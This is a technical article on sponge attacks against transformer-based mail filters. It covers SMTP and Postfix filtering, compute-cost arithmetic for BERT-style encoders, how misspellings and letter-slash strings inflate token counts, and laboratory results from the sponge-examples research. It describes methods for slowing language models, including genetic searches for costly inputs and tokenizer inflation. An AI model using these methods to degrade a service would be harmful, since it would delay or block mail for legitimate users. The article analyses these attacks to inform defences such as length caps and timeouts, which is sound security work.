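# Sponge attacks on transformer mail filters, and the defences of length caps, time limits and pre-filters

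## How a transformer mail filter works and how it can be made slow

In a sponge attack, an attacker tries to slow down or exhaust a machine-learning system by sending it inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and showed that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size, and that an attacker can search for the inputs that need the most. An input built or chosen for such an attack is called a sponge example.

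Some mail filters now use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language software, to label each incoming message as spam or not spam. Anyone may send mail, so an organisation that runs such a filter lets strangers choose the model's input. If some messages take much longer to classify than others, a sender can choose to send those, and everyone else's mail may wait behind them. How much a sender can slow the filter depends heavily on the type of model. Many of the large slowdowns in the research literature come from translators and chatbots, which write text, whereas a mail classifier only outputs a label.

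### From connection to delivery

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) describes SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to exchange messages. The sending server connects, identifies itself, and gives the sender's address in a MAIL command and each recipient's address in a RCPT command. After a DATA command, it transmits the message and ends it with a line containing only a full stop. The receiving server then replies with a three-digit code. A 250 code means the message is accepted, a code in the 500s means it is permanently refused, and a code in the 400s means a temporary failure, after which the sending server should try again later. Once the receiving server accepts a message, it must either deliver it or report that it could not.

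A mail server can start filtering before it receives a message's text. The *SMTPD PROXY README* in the manual for Postfix, a widely used open-source mail server, describes a first stage that looks up the client's network address in blocklists and rejects mail for nonexistent recipients. This stage is a pre-filter, a quick check that decides what happens to some messages before they reach the slower model. Mail that passes goes to a content filter, which may return it for delivery, discard it, quarantine it or reject it.

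Postfix can filter mail content in three ways. Its light, built-in pattern matching scans each message line by line as it arrives. An external filter can run before the server queues the message, while the sender is still waiting for a reply, or afterwards. A before-queue filter often connects through the milter protocol. According to the Postfix documentation, this protocol passes the SMTP commands, headers and body in turn to an outside program, which returns a verdict. Filtering before the queue lets the server refuse spam without mailing a rejection to a sender address that is usually forged, but the filter must finish in limited time and memory. An after-queue filter can be as elaborate as the administrator likes, but by then the server has accepted the mail and must do something with it. A slow classifier ties up connections if it runs before the queue and creates a backlog if it runs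 after.

A program first parses the message by undoing the transfer encoding, separating text from attachments, stripping HTML markup and picking out the parts to classify, typically the subject and body. A tokeniser cuts this text into units, the model turns the units into a score for each label, and a local policy uses the scores to choose an action, such as delivering the message to the inbox, moving it to the junk folder or refusing it. The policy also needs a rule for when no score arrives. The filter can either fail open, letting the mail through unfiltered, or fail closed, refusing or holding it.

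### Tokens, self-attention and the 512-token window

The units, called tokens, are words or word fragments from a fixed list, and the model's computation depends on the number of tokens, not characters. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used a list of 30,000 in *BERT*, the Google paper that introduced the model of that name. Familiar words generally take one token, while rare or misspelt words break into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a sixteen-character word that becomes four tokens under common English vocabularies. With one letter mistyped, "Athazagoraphpbia" becomes seven. A string of the same length that alternates letters with slashes becomes sixteen, so a sender can quadruple the number of tokens without adding characters.

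BERT is a transformer encoder that processes the whole text at once, so each token's representation can draw on the words to its left and right. The smaller of the two published versions represents each token as 768 numbers and passes them through twelve layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, and the scores determine how much each token contributes to the new representations of the others. There are 16,384 pairs to score with 128 tokens and 262,144 with 512, so four times as many tokens produce sixteen times as many pairs. Long sequences took so much computation that Devlin and colleagues ran 90% of the pre-training steps on sequences of 128 tokens and used 512 only for the rest. The computation in other parts of each layer grows in proportion to the token count, so the total for a message rises more slowly than the square of its length.

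The original BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, because it learns a separate vector for each position up to 512 and has none for later positions. A filter built on it therefore needs a length cap (a limit on how much text a processing stage accepts) and a rule for longer messages. Truncation drops the excess tokens and classifies the rest, which limits the computation but leaves the end of the message unread. The alternative is to split the text into several windows and run the model on each. This covers the whole message, but it lets the sender control the amount of computation unless something else limits the number of windows.

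BERT places a special classification token in front of every text. After the last layer, the 768 numbers for that token represent the whole message, and a small extra layer converts them into a score for each label. For two labels, this extra layer has 1,536 weights, in a model with 110 million parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast models that do not generate text, describes the result as class probabilities from a single forward pass, meaning one trip through the layers.

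A translation model produces one token of output, feeds that token back in, and runs again until it emits an end-of-sentence marker. The number of runs depends on the text the model produces, and a well-chosen input can delay the marker for a long time. Shumailov and colleagues used this to make Microsoft's Azure translator return thousands of characters for a fifty-character input. A BERT-style classifier has no such loop and outputs one label whatever the message contains.

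An attacker can still raise the token count up to the window's limit, add windows if the filter uses several, and burden the parser and tokeniser that run before the model. The attacker may also be able to exploit a model that varies how much computation it does for a given number of tokens. A fixed-depth model such as the original BERT runs all its layers on every input, so its computation depends only on the number of tokens. An early-exit model stops at an intermediate layer once its confidence is high enough. This saves computation on easy messages, but it gives an attacker a reason to write confusing ones.

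Shumailov and colleagues identify another source of variation, the number of zeros inside a network. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, and some specialised chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros requires more computation on those chips. This should matter little for BERT on ordinary hardware. Its activation function, GELU, seldom produces an exact zero, and standard GPU routines generally do not skip scattered zeros, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

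### An attack on availability

Security engineers usually sort attacks by what they damage: the confidentiality of data, the integrity of results, or the availability of a service. *How to jam neural networks*, the sponge researchers' announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper, noted that earlier attacks on machine learning had targeted the first two. A sponge attack targets availability by making the system slow or unreachable, whether or not its answers change. Official catalogues now treat it as a separate category. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists "energy-latency" attacks separately from evasion and matches the two to different entries in the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST.

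The usual measure of such an attack is the amplification factor, the resources used to process the attack input divided by those used for a comparable ordinary one. The result depends on which inputs count as comparable. Gu and colleagues call for a set of benign inputs matched for length and run on the same model and hardware under the same load, with the median as the denominator. They distinguish sponge examples in the strict sense from inputs that are simply oversized. Mail senders, though, are free to write long messages. On a fixed-depth model, a message that fills BERT's window should show a factor close to one against another message of 512 tokens. The factor may be higher against ordinary prose with the same number of characters, because ordinary prose breaks into fewer tokens, and it will be higher still against a two-line reply. All three figures can be correct, but an operator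 who planned capacity around typical mail will notice the last.

Flooding also attacks availability, but it does so by volume. The attacker sends so many requests, each needing little work, that bandwidth, connections or sockets run out. The standard remedies are rate limits and spare capacity. A sponge attack relies on the amount of work each request causes, so a modest number of well-formed messages may stay under every rate limit. The two attacks differ mainly in emphasis, since an attacker can also send sponge messages in bulk. The lower the amplification factor, the more messages the attack needs.

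In an evasion attack, the sender tries to get a message mislabelled. A sponge message can do harm even if it is labelled correctly, because processing it has already slowed the filter. Gu and colleagues note that monitoring only accuracy may therefore miss the attack. If the filter fails open, delivering mail it cannot classify in time, a sender who slows it enough can also get unfiltered mail into the inbox without having to fool the classifier.

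Sponge attacks most closely resemble an older kind of attack, the algorithmic-complexity attack, which feeds a program the input on which its algorithm performs worst. One classic form sends a lookup table many keys that all land in the same slot, which turns a quick lookup into a long search. Another exploits regular expressions, the compact patterns that programs use to search text. Some matching engines work by trial and error. Given the pattern `(a+)+$` and a run of the letter "a" followed by an exclamation mark, they try every way of dividing up the run before reporting that there is no match. Each extra letter roughly doubles the time, and thirty letters mean hundreds of millions of attempts. Mail software uses many regular expressions, and a carelessly written one can expose a server to this older attack before any neural network runs.

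Gu and colleagues call latency attacks a specialised form of this family, and they do share its main feature, which is that a well-formed input of ordinary size triggers disproportionate work. But a BERT-style classifier is less fragile than the comparison suggests. The work done by its self-attention grows with the square of the token count, far more slowly than that of a faulty regular expression, which can double with every added letter. The growth also stops when the input fills the model's window. An operator can therefore fill the window with arbitrary text, time the model, and estimate the longest a single pass will take on that machine, whereas the worst case for a faulty regular expression stays unknown until someone finds the fault.

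### What a sender controls and what a sender can learn

The sender of a message chooses its text, headers, encoding and attachments, its length up to the server's size limit, and how many copies to send and from where. The sender has no control over the hardware, how many messages the filter processes together, or the order of the checks. To reach the model, the message must be addressed to an existing recipient and come from an IP address that is not on the blocklists.

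An attacker gets little feedback from the filter. With a before-queue filter, the sending server receives a reply code and can time the pause before it, but that pause also includes network delay, other checks and any queue in front of the filter. If Postfix's connection to the filter fails, Postfix deliberately hides the cause and returns only "451 Error: queue file write error". With an after-queue filter, the pause doesn't include the classifier's time, because the server accepts the message before the classifier starts. An attacker who has a mailbox on the same system can learn more by sending test messages to it and noting when they arrive and in which folder.

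Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker by what each knows. The white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. The query-based attacker (in their terms, "interactive black-box") knows nothing about the model's internals but can send it unlimited inputs and measure the time or energy each one takes. The blind attacker can neither inspect the model nor measure its time or energy use, and sends sponge examples that worked on another model.

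For the first two, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random strings, ranks them by how much time or energy the model takes to process them, and keeps the top tenth. It then joins the left part of one survivor to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and repeats. The method needs a lot of feedback. Against the Azure translator, the pool held 500 strings and each run lasted 50 rounds, and all the experiments and tests on that service took around 200,000 queries. One run of that size would mean sending up to 25,000 emails to a single server, through checks designed to stop bulk senders. The researchers also assumed that the target had no rate limits, but few mail servers would lack them.

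The blind attacker is thus the realistic one for mail, and blindness is only a small handicap against a fixed-depth classifier. Shumailov and colleagues remark that anyone who knows a model's vocabulary can write the worst token sequence directly, without a search. Google published BERT's code and models with the BERT paper, so an attacker who guesses that a filter builds on BERT can count tokens on their own computer. Even without that guess, an attacker can send random strings, which made the language models in their tests do more work than natural text did. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to barrage jamming, the crude method of drowning a radio channel in noise. Knowing more about the filter helps mainly where the model's computation depends on the meaning of the text, as in early-exit models, or where the filter's parser has an undocumented weakness.

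### Kinds of evidence

The amplification factor alone does not determine whether mail stops. Gu and colleagues argue that the outcome also depends on the model's share of the total delay, the slack in the system, the caps already in place, whether queues let delays accumulate, and what happens to a late result. Different kinds of evidence bear on these points. Calculation from the model's design gives an upper limit on the operations one message can demand, but not the time they take. Laboratory experiments measure the time and energy used by a particular model and chip, often with one input at a time on an otherwise idle machine. Load simulations add the queue, and their accuracy depends on their assumptions about how mail arrives. Mail software documentation describes what a server does by default when a filter is late, though administrators change defaults. Reports from deployed systems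 show how slow filtering has affected real mail, but a stalled filter looks much the same whether an attacker or a badly formatted newsletter caused it. Tests of defences measure how much of a slowdown a cap or timeout removes, but only for the attacks tested.

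## The cost of a message, worked out on paper

Nearly all the arithmetic in a BERT-style classifier is matrix multiplication, and the amount depends only on the size of the model and the number of tokens in the message. An operator can therefore work out the cost of a message in advance from three numbers: the token count *n*, the width *d* (how many numbers represent each token) and the number of layers *L*. The usual unit is the multiply-add, one multiplication whose result the processor adds to a running total. One pass through a standard encoder takes about

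L(12nd² + 2n²d)

multiply-adds.

### Where the formula comes from

*Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023) lists every matrix multiplication in an encoder layer, and the formula follows from that list. A layer begins by computing three new versions of each token's *d* numbers, called the query, the key and the value. For each version, it multiplies the token's numbers by a *d* × *d* table of weights, which takes *d*² multiply-adds. Computing all three versions for *n* tokens therefore takes 3*nd*² multiply-adds.

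Self-attention then scores each token against every token, including itself. For each of the *n*² pairs, the layer multiplies the *d* numbers in one token's query by the corresponding numbers in the other's key and adds up the products, so the scoring takes n²d multiplications. BERT-base, the smaller published version, splits its 768 numbers among twelve "heads" that score the pairs separately, but twelve heads with 64 numbers each do the same amount of work as one head with 768. Next, the layer builds a new representation of each token by adding up the values of all the tokens in proportion to their scores, which takes another n²d. Finally, it multiplies the results by a further *d* × *d* table of weights, which takes nd².

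The rest of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's *d* numbers to 4*d* and shrinks them back to *d*. Each step takes 4d² multiplications per token, so the network adds 8nd² for *n* tokens. The layer's total is 12nd² + 2n²d, and a model with *L* layers does this *L* times.

The 12nd² term comes from the model using every weight in its layers once for each token. BERT-base has about 85 million weights in its twelve layers, so each token requires about 85 million multiply-adds, plus its share of the comparisons.

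The formula leaves out some small steps, such as looking up the tokens' initial vectors, rescaling intermediate results and producing the final label. Kachuee and Sharifkhani (2022), in *Latency Adjustable Transformer Encoder for Language Understanding*, calculated that the lookup and the label together take less than 0.005% of the operations for a 512-token text. They also timed the model on film reviews and found that the encoder layers took 99.8% of the running time. A mail filter therefore needs almost no more computation to choose between twenty labels than between two. Their figure for self-attention, 25% of the operations, is too low because their expression squares the number of layers instead of the number of tokens. The correct share is about a third, counting the queries, keys and values as they do.

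Published counts also differ by a factor of two, because some researchers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Kim and colleagues do this and get 97 billion operations for BERT-base with 512 tokens. Half of that is 48.5 billion, while the formula gives 48.3 billion. The small steps account for the difference.

### Nearly linear up to 512 tokens

The table gives the computation, in billions of multiply-adds, for BERT-base's dimensions (*d* = 768, *L* = 12). The original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the last two rows describe a hypothetical model with the same dimensions and a longer window.

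| Tokens | Work with the weights | Work on pairs of tokens | Total | Pairs' share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 5.4 | 0.08 | 5.5 | 1% |
| 128 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 3% |
| 512 | 43.5 | 4.8 | 48.3 | 10% |
| 4,608 | 391 | 391 | 783 | 50% |
| 8,192 | 696 | 1,237 | 1,933 | 64% |

The filter needs 5.5 billion multiply-adds to process a short reply of 64 tokens and 48.3 billion to process a message that fills the window. The full window is 8 times as long and takes 8.8 times as much computation. If all of the computation grew with the square of the length, the full window would take 64 times as much.

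The computation needed to compare tokens grows with the square of a message's length, but it is a small part of the total for a message of ordinary length. The formula can be rewritten as 12nd²L × (1 + n/6d), where n/6d is the ratio of the comparisons to all the other computation. For BERT-base, this ratio is 0.11 at 512 tokens, the length of its window. The comparisons equal everything else when *n* = 6*d*, which is 4,608 tokens for BERT-base, or nine times its window. This crossover depends on the model's width, not its depth. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, it comes at 6,144 tokens.

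Timings on ordinary processors agree with this part of the calculation. Kim and colleagues profiled BERT-base on an Intel server chip and found that work with the weights took most of the time at 128 to 512 tokens, and that the comparisons took most of it only in longer texts. *Optimizing Inference Performance of Transformers on CPUs* (2021) also reports that the feed-forward network typically takes longer than attention.

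For a fixed-depth filter with a single 512-token window, the largest possible amplification factor in operations is 8.8 compared with a 64-token reply and 4.3 compared with a 128-token message. Compared with a message that already fills the window, it is 1, whatever words the attacker chooses. A filter that splits long messages into several windows does up to 48.3 billion multiply-adds per window, so an 8,192-token message split into sixteen windows can take 773 billion.

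### Encoders with longer windows

Newer encoders can read much longer texts in one pass, which raises the maximum computation a message can require. An encoder with BERT-base's dimensions and full attention needs about 1,930 billion multiply-adds to read 8,192 tokens. This is 40 times as many as for 512 tokens and about 350 times as many as for the 64-token reply. It is also 2.5 times as many as for the same text read in sixteen separate windows, because each token is compared with all the others, not only those in its own window.

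*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an encoder with an 8,192-token window that avoids much of this extra work. In every third layer, each token attends to the whole text. In the other layers, it attends only to a sliding window of 128 tokens, which is called local attention. The comparisons in a local layer take 2 × 128 × nd multiply-adds, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Warner and colleagues tested this design against full attention in every layer and found no loss of accuracy.

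If BERT-base used the same pattern, with four global layers and eight local ones, the work for 8,192 tokens would drop from 1,930 billion multiply-adds to about 1,120 billion, or 23 times the work of an ordinary 512-token pass. ModernBERT's base version has the same width as BERT-base, but it has 22 layers, eight of them global, and narrower feed-forward networks. It needs about 1,750 billion multiply-adds for a full window, compared with 3,170 billion if every layer used full attention. Local attention thus removes nearly half the work, but the longest message still takes 29 times as much as one of 512 tokens. At about 9,200 tokens, just beyond the end of the window, the comparisons in the global layers would take as much work as everything else combined.

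ModernBERT also saves computation by unpadding. Models usually process messages in batches and pad the shorter ones with blank tokens to make them all the same length, so a short reply can take as much computation as the long message beside it. ModernBERT removes the blanks and joins the texts into one sequence, while keeping attention within each text. As a result, *n* in the formula is the number of tokens in the message itself, whatever else is in the batch. Unpadding doesn't reduce the computation needed for a long message.

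*NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) describes a later encoder for text and images with a window of 16,384 tokens. In its smaller version only three of the 17 layers are global, and in the others a token attends to either 256 or 1,024 tokens on each side. By the same arithmetic, this removes about three quarters of the work on pairs in a full window. But the window is twice as long as ModernBERT's, so a sender can submit twice as many tokens in one message unless the operator sets a lower limit.

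In speed tests, the operation count closely predicted how much two full-attention encoders slowed on long texts, but it overestimated the slowdown for ModernBERT. For a full-attention model as wide as BERT-base, the formula predicts that each token takes 2.5 times as much computation in an 8,192-token text as in a 512-token one. Warner and colleagues timed two such encoders, NomicBERT and GTE, on a consumer graphics card and found that they took 2.5 and 2.6 times as long per token on the longer texts. ModernBERT took only 1.2 times as long, although its operation count implies 1.8.

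A medical version of ModernBERT behaved similarly on a data-centre card. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *BioClinical ModernBERT*, measured 76,200 tokens per second on 512-token texts and 71,100 on 8,192-token texts. They also tested another medical encoder, which *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) had presented as an adaptation of ModernBERT. Its speed fell from 86,200 tokens per second on the short texts to 28,800 on the long ones. Sounack and colleagues checked its configuration file and found an ordinary BERT architecture with the window extended to 8,192 tokens. An operator relying on the name would have expected long messages to take well under half as long as they did.

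Speeds in tokens per second are also easy to misread. *mmBERT* (2025) reports that its multilingual encoder processes as many tokens per second at 8,192 tokens as other models do at 512. The longer message still takes about sixteen times as long, because it has sixteen times as many tokens.

### More tokens from the same number of characters

Since the computation is nearly proportional to the token count, a sender who gets more tokens out of the same number of characters increases the computation by about the same factor. Misspelt and rare strings produce more tokens because of how developers build a model's vocabulary. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large collection of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common words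 end up as single tokens, while strings that seldom or never occurred in the collection stay split into several.

The misspelling in the example from Shumailov and colleagues took "Athazagoraphobia" from four tokens to seven because the vocabulary has an entry for the ending "aphobia" but none for "aphpbia", which breaks into "aph", "p", "bi" and "a". If a sender could achieve the same increase throughout a 128-token message, the message would grow to 224 tokens and require 20 billion multiply-adds instead of 11.2 billion. Alternating letters and slashes would quadruple the token count, enough to fill BERT's window.

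Shumailov and colleagues explain that older language systems were immune to this because they replaced every unknown word with the same placeholder token. Splitting words into pieces made the models more accurate, but it also made the amount of computation depend on spelling. Random strings take more computation than natural text because they rarely match the vocabulary's longer entries and so split into more pieces.

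Inflation lets a sender reach the ceiling of 48.3 billion for a single 512-token window with less text, but it cannot raise that ceiling. At four characters per token, the rate for the correctly spelt word, filling the window takes about 2,000 characters, and at one character per token it takes about 500. Most mail servers accept far longer messages, so a sender can also fill the window by writing more. Inflation is more useful where a filter limits characters or bytes and either has a long window or splits the text into as many windows as it needs. A cap of 8,000 characters, for instance, would admit about 2,000 tokens of ordinary text but up to 8,000 tokens of letters and slashes.

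Honest mail can also produce more tokens if the vocabulary suits its language poorly. Lac and Wu compared tokenisers on the same text in 14 languages and found that NeoMME's, which they had trained on many languages, produced 44.4% fewer tokens than ModernBERT's. ModernBERT's developers trained it mainly on English. It needed 1.8 times as many tokens as NeoMME, about the same increase as the misspelling caused. NeoMME's coverage is weaker in languages that its developers did not choose to include, so training a vocabulary on more languages reduces the problem but does not remove it.

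NeoMME's vocabulary gives every digit its own token, so a long tracking number takes many tokens for its length. It also represents characters it does not contain as individual bytes, with one token per byte. The standard text encoding uses up to four bytes per character, so a rare symbol can take up to four tokens, and a message that stays within a character limit can contain more tokens than that limit.

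### From operations to seconds

Kachuee and Sharifkhani write that a model's delay is directly related to its number of operations, but *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) warns that this count alone can be very misleading. The count leaves out the time spent fetching numbers from memory. A processor that does little arithmetic with each number it fetches spends much of its time waiting. Engineers describe this with arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte loaded from memory. Two steps with the same operation count can take very different amounts of time if their intensities differ.

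Kim and colleagues calculated the operations and memory traffic for BERT-base. In a 512-token text, the small steps that the formula omits make up 0.4% of the operations but 37% of the memory traffic, because many of them read and write large tables of scores while doing hardly any arithmetic. When the text grows from 128 tokens to 512, the operations increase 4.3 times and the traffic only threefold, because much of the traffic comes from loading the weights, which the processor must do however long the text is. From 512 tokens to 4,096, the operations increase 14 times and the traffic 27 times, as the tables of scores come to account for most of the traffic. On a machine that is short of memory bandwidth, the formula may therefore overstate the growth in time within BERT's 512-token window and understate it beyond. The traffic figures are also calculations, and they assume one byte per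 number and the best possible reuse of loaded data.

Much of the extra memory traffic for long texts is avoidable. A program called FlashAttention computes the scores in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory, so it never stores the whole table. The result is exactly the same and the number of multiply-adds is essentially unchanged, but *Clinical ModernBERT* describes the memory requirement as growing almost in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to its square.

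*Avey-B* (Acharya and Hammoud, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The study ran two encoders, ModernBERT and NeoBERT, with and without FlashAttention on texts of up to 96,000 tokens, and fitted a curve to the decline in tokens per second on long texts. If the running time grew with the square of the length, doubling the length would halve the speed. With FlashAttention, NeoBERT lost about 43% of its speed with each doubling. Without it, NeoBERT lost about 59%, more than the operation count can explain, and both models ran out of memory before the longest texts. Few filters would accept messages that long, but the comparison shows that an operator who installs a long-window model without the software it was designed for may get much slower results from the same arithmetic.

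Short messages depart from the formula for a different reason. However short the text, the processor must load the weights and start a long series of small programs on each pass. Acharya and Hammoud found that this fixed overhead dominates when there are few tokens, so the speed in tokens per second at first rises with length and only later falls. Long messages are therefore less effective for an attacker than the operation counts suggest, because the overhead also slows the ordinary messages they are compared with. If the overhead took as long as the arithmetic for a 64-token reply, a full BERT window would take 4.9 times as long as the reply, instead of 8.8 times. The actual ratio depends on the machine and has to be measured.

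When a filter processes messages in a batch, it loads the weights once for all of them and shares the overhead, so the batch takes less time than its messages would take one at a time. Batching also makes published speeds hard to compare. *Chinese ModernBERT with Whole-Word Masking* (2025) reports 172,046 tokens per second for 512-token texts and 180,100 for texts of about 8,000 tokens. The higher speed can't be attributed to length alone, because the short texts ran in batches of 32 and the long ones in batches of eight, so each batch of long texts gave the processor about four times as many tokens to work on at once.

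## Laboratory tests on fixed-depth models

Shumailov and colleagues ran the first laboratory experiment on sponge examples, released in 2020 and revised in 2021. They attacked RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained for longer, on three language tasks, and also attacked four translation models. On the two tasks most like spam filtering, hostile text of 50 characters took RoBERTa about 1.3 times as long to process as ordinary text of the same length. On the third task it took more than 20 times as long, probably because the software for that task runs the model on many versions of each input.

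### The search and the measurements

The researchers produced the hostile text with the genetic algorithm described earlier, using a pool of 1,000 strings and 1,000 rounds, so the search could evaluate up to a million strings per target. The attacker had full access to the model and ranked the strings by an estimate of the operations each one required. All the strings in a test had the same number of characters, so a string ranked highly only if it made the model do more work per character.

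For comparison, the researchers used ordinary text from each task's evaluation data and randomly generated strings. They processed one input at a time on a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card (GPU), and recorded the time and energy. They also estimated the energy for a simulated chip designed for neural networks. The simulator counts operations and memory accesses, using values of 1,950 picojoules to fetch one number from main memory and 3.7 to multiply two numbers, so one fetch uses as much energy as 527 multiplications. It can't estimate time, which matters most for a mail queue.

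The main results list GPU times in milliseconds, but the unit must be seconds. In the RoBERTa test that used the most energy, the sponge text took 160 joules and a listed time of 0.93. If that time were in milliseconds, the card would have drawn 172 kilowatts, far above its 250-watt limit, whereas a time in seconds gives 172 watts.

### Small slowdowns on two tasks, a large one on the third

The three tasks come from standard collections of language tests. In CoLA, the model classifies a sentence as grammatically acceptable or not. In MNLI, it classifies two sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), it identifies which noun a pronoun refers to.

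The table gives the amplification factors on the GPU, with ordinary text of the same length as the baseline.

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge text | Time, random text | Time, sponge text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoLA | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| CoLA | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| MNLI | 15 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| MNLI | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
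| WSC | 15 | 3.15 | 8.89 | 2.02 | 5.51 |
| WSC | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 10.16 | 20.56 |
| English–French translation | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 2.51 | 3.89 |
| English–German translation (2016 model) | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 1.46 | 24.18 |
| English–German translation (2018 model) | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 1.20 | 26.49 |
| English–Russian translation | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 2.46 | 22.85 |

On CoLA and MNLI, 15 characters of sponge text caused no slowdown. With 50 characters, the time rose by 27% on CoLA and 30% on MNLI, from about 0.03 seconds to about 0.04, while the energy roughly doubled. The energy rose more than the time because the card draws more power under heavier load. On the simulated chip, whose figures don't depend on the card's behaviour, the energy increase was about 1.5 times for both tasks.

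These factors are smaller than one would expect from the number of tokens. Fifty characters of ordinary English make about 12 tokens, while a string of the same length that breaks into single characters makes about 50 and requires four times as many operations. But with so little text, the fixed overhead of a pass hides most of the difference. On the simulated chip, processing 50 characters of ordinary CoLA text took only 1% more energy than processing 15, probably because most of the energy went into loading the model's weights.

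Fifty characters is about the length of a subject line. Shumailov and colleagues expected a much stronger effect on longer texts, but a classifier's window limits it. Suppose ordinary text has four characters per token and hostile text has one, and a filter with BERT-base's dimensions truncates messages at 512 tokens. The formula for the number of operations then gives the widest gap at about 500 characters, where the hostile message fills the window and requires 4.3 times as many operations as the ordinary one. At 1,000 characters the factor falls to 2.2, because the filter processes more of the ordinary text but truncates the extra hostile text. At about 2,000 characters both messages fill the window and require the same number of operations.

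### Why the pronoun task is different

The most energy RoBERTa used on a 50-character string was 7 joules on CoLA and 160 on WSC. A single pass takes about the same amount of computation whatever the task, so the software must be doing something beyond a single pass over those 50 characters for WSC.

Shumailov and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the software may account for it. They took their models from FairSeq, a toolkit that includes RoBERTa. According to OpenI's *RoBERTa* page, a copy of the toolkit's instructions, an MNLI question needs one ordinary prediction call. Pronouns go through a separate function, which also requires spaCy, a program that analyses grammar.

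The function first needs a list of nouns that the pronoun might refer to. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how RoBERTa treats the task as a multiple-choice question. In a sentence about a trophy that won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, spaCy finds the candidate phrases, such as the trophy and the suitcase. The software replaces the pronoun with a blank, and the model estimates how likely each candidate is to fill it. The calculation covers every candidate found in the sentence, according to the training instructions reproduced on Hugging Face's page *RoBERTa (large) fine-tuned on Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) data*.

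The method came from *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), which gives each candidate as many blanks as it has tokens. The model therefore has to process a separate version of the sentence for each candidate length. A hostile string can add work both by containing more fragments that spaCy takes for noun phrases and by making each fragment break into more tokens, and the two effects multiply.

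The measurements fit this explanation. Processing even ordinary text of 50 characters took 1.8 times as much GPU energy on WSC as on CoLA. Lengthening random strings from 15 characters to 50, a factor of 3.3, raised energy use sixfold on WSC but only doubled it on CoLA. Self-attention can't explain the faster growth on WSC, because comparing tokens is a tiny part of the work in texts this short.

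Results for random strings of the same length also varied much more on WSC than on CoLA. On the simulated chip, the standard deviation for 50-character strings was 20% of the average on WSC and less than 1% on CoLA. Differences in the number of candidates per string would produce such a spread, but Shumailov and colleagues did not report those numbers, so this explanation is an inference.

RoBERTa has a fixed depth, and the repeated work comes from the way developers set up the task. Liu and colleagues note that the benchmark's own baseline makes one yes-or-no decision about one marked phrase. They tried both approaches with RoBERTa, and the multiple-choice method answered 86% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80% for the baseline's method, which gives developers a reason to accept the extra computation. That computation can also be limited. Hugging Face describes a version for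 a related set of questions, WinoGrande, that always has exactly two candidates, so the text can't add more.

A mail filter that reads a message once and returns a label resembles CoLA. It would resemble WSC if it ran the model separately on every link, sentence or quoted reply in the message, with no limit on the number. Splitting a long message into windows is a milder case, because the number of passes grows only in proportion to the message's length.

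### Where the factor of 30 comes from

The original paper's summary says that sponge examples frequently increase language models' processing time and energy use thirtyfold. Apart from WSC, only translation models showed increases close to that. Sponge text raised their GPU energy use by a factor of 4.3 to 30.8 and their processing time by a factor of 3.9 to 26.5.

The translators' inputs were only 15 characters long. At one token per character, a hostile input of that length has perhaps four times as many tokens as an ordinary one, which can't by itself produce a factor of 25 or 30. RoBERTa showed no slowdown on CoLA and MNLI with inputs of the same size. The rest comes from the output, because a translator runs again for each token it writes. Shumailov and colleagues report that the search learned to make the output as long as possible.

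On the simulated chip, some translations appear to have run until the software stopped them. For three of the four translators, the sponge examples all used almost exactly the same energy, about 48,000 to 50,000 millijoules depending on the translator, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 millijoules. Ordinary sentences on the same models varied by hundreds of millijoules. Such uniformity is expected if every output reached a fixed maximum length. The English–French translator had the smallest factor, and its sponge examples still varied, so they had probably not reached the limit.

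Later papers have repeated the figure without this distinction. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which studies attacks on a different type of neural network, defines sponge examples as inputs that maximise the resources used in a forward pass and cites increases of roughly 30 times for language models. In the translators, most of the increase came from running many more passes. A classifier that makes one pass per message has no output to lengthen, so neither this figure nor the much larger slowdown of Microsoft's Azure translator applies to it.

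### Random text does nearly as well

On CoLA and MNLI, the search improved only slightly on random characters. At 50 characters, sponge text used 11% more energy than random text and took 2 to 3% longer to process. Nearly all the searches levelled off within 100 rounds, so a longer search would not have helped much.

Optimisation mattered much more on the other tasks. On WSC, sponge text took twice as long as random text. On the 2018 English–German translator, random text took 1.2 times as long as ordinary text, and sponge text took 26.5 times as long. Optimisation can find strings that delay the end of a translation, which random characters seldom do. It can add little to the running time of a single-pass classifier once nearly every character is a separate token.

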